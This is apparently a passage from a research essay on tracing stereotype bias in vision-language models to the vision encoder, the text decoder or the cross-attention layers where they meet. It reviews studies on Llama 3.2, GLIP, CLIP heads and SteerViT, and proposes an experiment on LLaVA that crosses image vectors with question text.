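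There are at least three possible explanations for a decoder head that attends to the man's face. The head could be copying a vector that the encoder has already made chef-like. It could be copying only "male", which a later part of the decoder links to "chef" just as it would link the written word. Or training on pictures could have changed the head's own matrices so that they turn a male face into support for "man" when the question mentions a chef. In all three cases, the attention map could look the same, and patching the head could reduce the stereotype effect.

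### Llama 3.2 with and without pictures

Raj and colleagues tried to separate the vision encoder's effect from the text decoder's by asking Llama 3.2 their decision questions with and without the pictures. The model chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often with the pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often without them. Raj and colleagues conclude that the vision component helps Europeans and biases the model against Asians.

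In the run without pictures, the answer options still name both people's identities, so the run measures which identity words the model prefers for a role. This is a reasonable way to look for associations from text, especially if Meta froze the text model while training the vision parts.

However, the difference between the two runs does not measure the encoder's contribution alone, because a picture can also weaken the influence of the words by giving the model something else to base its choice on. Suppose the model chooses a Chinese person over a British one 60% of the time from the words alone. If adding a picture made the choice random, the Chinese person would lose 10 percentage points and the British person would gain 10, even though nothing in the image vectors favoured either of them. This is unlikely to fully explain the result for Chinese people, whom the models rarely chose in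 a separate test with pictures of cooking, but it could account for some of the shifts.

Removing the picture also removes the clothing, the kitchen and the people's positions. With each pair shown in only one left–right order, a preference for one side could look like a preference for a nationality. The cross-attention heads also lose their input, so any association formed there disappears along with those from the encoder. The results measure how often the model chose each nationality, so they don't show whether pictures strengthen the link between men and chefs.

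Models also showed more bias with pictures than with text on two newer benchmarks. *Melange* (2026) turns questions from BBQ, the text benchmark, into pictures. This lowered the models' fairness score by 0.291 on average, although they identified the depicted attributes with 90–95% accuracy. About three quarters of their biased answers matched the human stereotype. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a benchmark about education, used GPT-4o to compare pictures with written descriptions. Bias was negligible with descriptions and rose sharply with pictures, particularly for race, socioeconomic status and health.

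*Edu-MMBias* suggests that this could happen because pictures bypass safeguards trained on text, which would not require a biased encoder. The association could have been in the language model all along, with training suppressing it only when the identity appeared in words. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors to the language model, though not errors about social groups. It studies cases where models follow the wording of a prompt over the evidence in the picture, and treats the language model's statistical expectations as the source of the problem.

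Marin-Llobet and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about gender. When they gave a model occupation names without pictures, the female association of words like "nurse" and "florist" grew in the late layers, whereas it had shrunk in image tokens. They infer that the associations in the image tokens originate in the vision encoder. The image-token association also shrank, though less, in a version of Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction tuning, so safeguards added during instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

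The contrast is good evidence that the decoder processes pictures and words differently. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured the image tokens inside the decoder, and their text-only run shows that the language model also has the association. Attributing an association to the encoder requires measuring it in the encoder's output, before the decoder changes it.

### An object detector with more bias on the image side

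Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, made an early attempt to divide bias between image and text. They applied causal mediation analysis to GLIP, which finds objects in a picture from a list of names. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and a module that combines the two, but it doesn't write text. Their measure compares how often the model reports objects that aren't there:

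bias = sum over objects of |false-positive rate with men − false-positive rate with women|

GLIP falsely detected most pets and indoor objects more often in pictures of women, and most outdoor objects, such as vehicles, more often in pictures of men. Weng and colleagues then removed gender from the image and the text one at a time.

| Input to GLIP | Bias on MSCOCO | Bias on PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
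| Unchanged | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| People masked in the picture | 0.967 (33% lower) | 0.664 (13% lower) |
| "Man" or "woman" replaced by "person" | 1.212 (15% lower) | 0.720 (6% lower) |

Changing only the attention heads of the image encoder had about 53% of the effect of masking people. Intervening on both the image and text encoders reduced the bias more than intervening on either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. The two encoders' contributions therefore overlap, so assigning each a fixed share of the bias would be misleading.

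The comparison favours the image side. The text was a list of object names, which gave a gender word little to influence, and Weng and colleagues say this probably affected the result. Masking a person also hides their posture, clothes and anything they are holding, so part of the 33% may be unrelated to gender. The PASCAL-SENTENCE figures are also noisy. Randomly splitting the pictures of one gender into two groups gave scores of 0.341 for men and 0.381 for women, nearly half the original score.

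In a second experiment, Weng and colleagues removed gender more selectively. They averaged each picture's features with those of a version showing a face of the opposite gender, which lowered the bias on MSCOCO by 22%. Averaging the text features in a similar way lowered it by 8%. The model's detection score fell only slightly with the altered faces, from 46.6 to 46.2. This is better evidence that gender cues in the image matter, but the model tested was still a detector with very simple text.

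### Gender heads in CLIP

Work on CLIP is closer to the chef case because LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares bias in the vectors of models like CLIP with bias in the pictures and captions they retrieve. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues looked for the individual heads responsible for bias. They had a version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads choose among 42 occupations for 25,416 photographs from FACET, and it was right 64.3% of the time.

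The errors followed a familiar stereotype. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. To measure such differences, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V, which for two genders is:

V = √(χ² / N)

Here N is the number of photographs, and χ² measures how far the predictions for men and women depart from those expected if gender made no difference. V is 0 if the two sets of predictions have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After a correction for multiple tests, 19 occupations showed a significant difference by gender and 7 by age.

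CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its heads and feed-forward blocks, and it lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over all photographs of an occupation. They compared that average with the text vector for the occupation and with text vectors for groups such as "male" and "older", each built from five phrases.

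A head became a candidate if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation. It had to align clearly more with one demographic group than with the next closest, and it had to align more than negligibly with the occupation. To set the thresholds, Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations and removed the heads each one selected. They kept the combination that gave the lowest average V without reducing accuracy. For gender, that combination selected four heads in the last three layers.

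They tested the heads with mean ablation. As a control, they repeated the ablation ten times on the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|
| None (gender) | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads | 64.16% | 0.381 |
| None (age) | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Three age heads | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% | 0.226 |

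The reduction for gender was far larger than the variation among the random sets (standard deviation 0.002). The comparison still slightly favors the chosen heads, because they were the best result of a search on the same photographs. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

Most of the reduction for doctors came from head 4 of layer 23, the last layer counting from 0. Ablating this head alone lowered V from 0.399 to 0.237, which is 87% of the reduction from ablating all four heads. The share of female doctors that CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 26.3%, while the share for male doctors hardly changed. For craftspeople, the same head accounted for about 90% of the reduction.

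This is much stronger evidence than the chef study has for its four heads. However, ablating all four gender heads lowered the overall V by only 5%, so most of the gender difference must depend on something else. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 points for nurses, because the model now labelled some nurses as doctors.

The results for age were weaker. CLIP correctly labelled 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and ablating the three age heads made V for guards slightly worse. Age may be spread over many heads, or the ranking method may be poor at finding the heads that encode it. There were also only 29 older guards. Head 4 of layer 23 was on both the age and gender lists, so it isn't purely a gender head.

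A head in CLIP's image encoder that raises the score for "nurse" might recognise women rather than encode a stereotype, while the association between women and nursing lies in CLIP's text vector for "nurse". The head would then raise the score even if the image encoder did not associate women with any occupation. The question of where the stereotype arises therefore also applies within CLIP, between its image and text encoders.

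The most important head in the CLIP study is also unlikely to affect LLaVA directly, because it is in the vision encoder's last layer. By default, LLaVA takes its patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. It also discards the summary vector that CLIP uses for classification, and the study examined only contributions to that vector. LLaVA could still receive similar information from earlier heads, but testing this would require measuring that information in the patch vectors.

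Other researchers have used CLIP's heads to reduce bias. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) uses labelled inputs to find heads that encode demographic information, then sets their outputs to zero or replaces them with demographic prototypes, again only in the summary vector. It reports significantly less gender and ethnicity bias in retrieval and classification, without a loss of performance. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) ablates heads that carry misleading cues and strengthens the useful part of heads that carry the correct category. Mean and zero ablation worked equally well. Both papers show that changing encoder heads can change CLIP's biases, but neither tests what a text decoder would do with the altered vectors.

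### A bias that forms where text meets image

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of bias that arises where text and vision meet. It studies SteerViT, which takes a picture and a phrase such as "the red car" and produces a heatmap of where the phrase applies. SteerViT's developers froze an existing vision encoder and an existing text encoder, then trained a few small parts and six cross-attention layers that feed the text into the vision encoder.

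Azizi and colleagues showed the model synthetic pictures of four people who differed only in perceived race, and rotated the people through all four positions. They then gave it phrases such as "the thief", which nothing in the picture justified applying to anyone. The model selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words.

To find where this came from, they kept the picture fixed and gave some cross-attention layers the real phrase and the rest "the person".

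| Layers that received the real phrase | Crime minus occupation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All six | 9.2 |
| Only the first four | 0.8 |
| Only the last two | 8.6 |
| Only the fifth | 2.5 |
| Only the sixth | 6.0 |

Giving the phrase to the last two layers alone reproduced 93% of the contrast, and withholding it from those two removed 91%. Switching off the fifth layer also removed most of the contrast but lowered the model's accuracy at pointing to ordinary objects from 82.6% to 66.4%. Swapping the text is a cleaner test because it leaves every layer working.

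The contrast between crime and occupation words does not seem to come from either frozen encoder alone. In the text encoder, crime words were no closer to "Black" than occupation words were. Without the added layers, the heatmap is the same for every phrase, so the vision encoder can't produce the contrast by itself. Its output does contain information about race, which a simple classifier identified correctly 61% of the time, compared with 19% for always guessing the most common category. The added layers didn't learn the association from examples containing "criminal" or "thief", because neither word appeared in their training phrases.

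Retraining only the added parts reduced the contrast from 9.2 to 1.4 points. This fits the explanation but would be weak evidence without the text swaps, because a later component can learn to cancel a bias that arose earlier.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 17.2 points when it allowed for the choice of words as well as pictures, and the contrast was only 2.6 points on real photographs. Four other models showed no such contrast, including Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that writes text. However, Qwen2.5-VL pointed to a woman 40.7 points more often for jobs stereotyped as female than for jobs stereotyped as male. That difference is much closer to the chef question, but Azizi and colleagues did not trace it to any layer.

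Zhao and colleagues compared encoder and decoder layers in models that generate text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they attributed about 34% of the gender effect on FACET to vision layers. In InstructBLIP, whose connector also takes the question as input, the figure was close to zero, but vision layers became dominant when the question didn't name an occupation.

The 34% figure for LLaVA is hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues mixed activations from two runs that differed only in the gender word in the question, which LLaVA's vision encoder never receives. The encoder's activations should be identical in both runs, so replacing them should change nothing. The 34% can't be the encoder's share of the bias unless the procedure altered something else, and testing the encoder requires changing the image.

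### Crossing image vectors and question text

LLaVA's vision encoder processes the image without the question, so a researcher can store the image vectors from one run and combine them with the text from another. The researcher can then vary the gender cues in the image independently of those in the text.

The researcher starts with *VIGNETTE*'s pictures of a man and a woman doing the same thing, in both left–right orders, and makes a copy of each that hides the two people's genders. The question also comes in two versions. One says which person is the man and which is the woman, and the other doesn't. The answer options are always "left" and "right". For each combination, the researcher measures the stereotype effect, this time as a preference for the man's side. The results might look like this:

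| Genders visible in the picture | Genders stated in the text | Stereotype effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.1 |

The first row is a check that the edited pictures hide gender. In the second row, the prompt gives the genders only in words, so the 0.6 can't come from gender associations in the image vectors. To test whether the association behind the 0.6 predates training on pictures, the researcher can give the original language model (Vicuna or Mistral for LLaVA-1.6-7B) a written description of the scene.

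The visible picture has a larger effect, 1.0. The extra 0.4 could come from the vision encoder or from the interaction between image and text, or the picture might be a stronger cue to gender than a sentence. If the picture and the sentence worked through entirely separate associations, the last row would be about 1.6. A result of 1.1 would suggest that they mostly trigger the same association, much as Weng and colleagues' two interventions overlapped.

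To test the encoder, the researcher also finds the direction in the image vectors that separates chefs from other workers, using pictures of men only and then of women only. Fitting the direction within each gender helps keep gender out of it. The researcher then removes the difference between the man and the woman along that direction before the vectors reach the decoder. If the effect in the third row falls from 1.0 to 0.7, about 0.3 of it depended on the encoder representing the man as more chef-like. Removing a random direction should change the effect much less, and the model should still be able to tell which person is the man.

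The four heads can then be tested in the same conditions. If patching them reduces the effect just as much when gender appears only in the text, they are probably using an association that doesn't depend on seeing the man's face. If patching them reduces the effect only when his gender is visible, and no longer does so once the encoder's chef difference is gone, they were passing on the encoder's association. If patching still reduces the effect without that difference, and the original language model shows no stereotype when it reads the description, the association probably formed during training on pictures.
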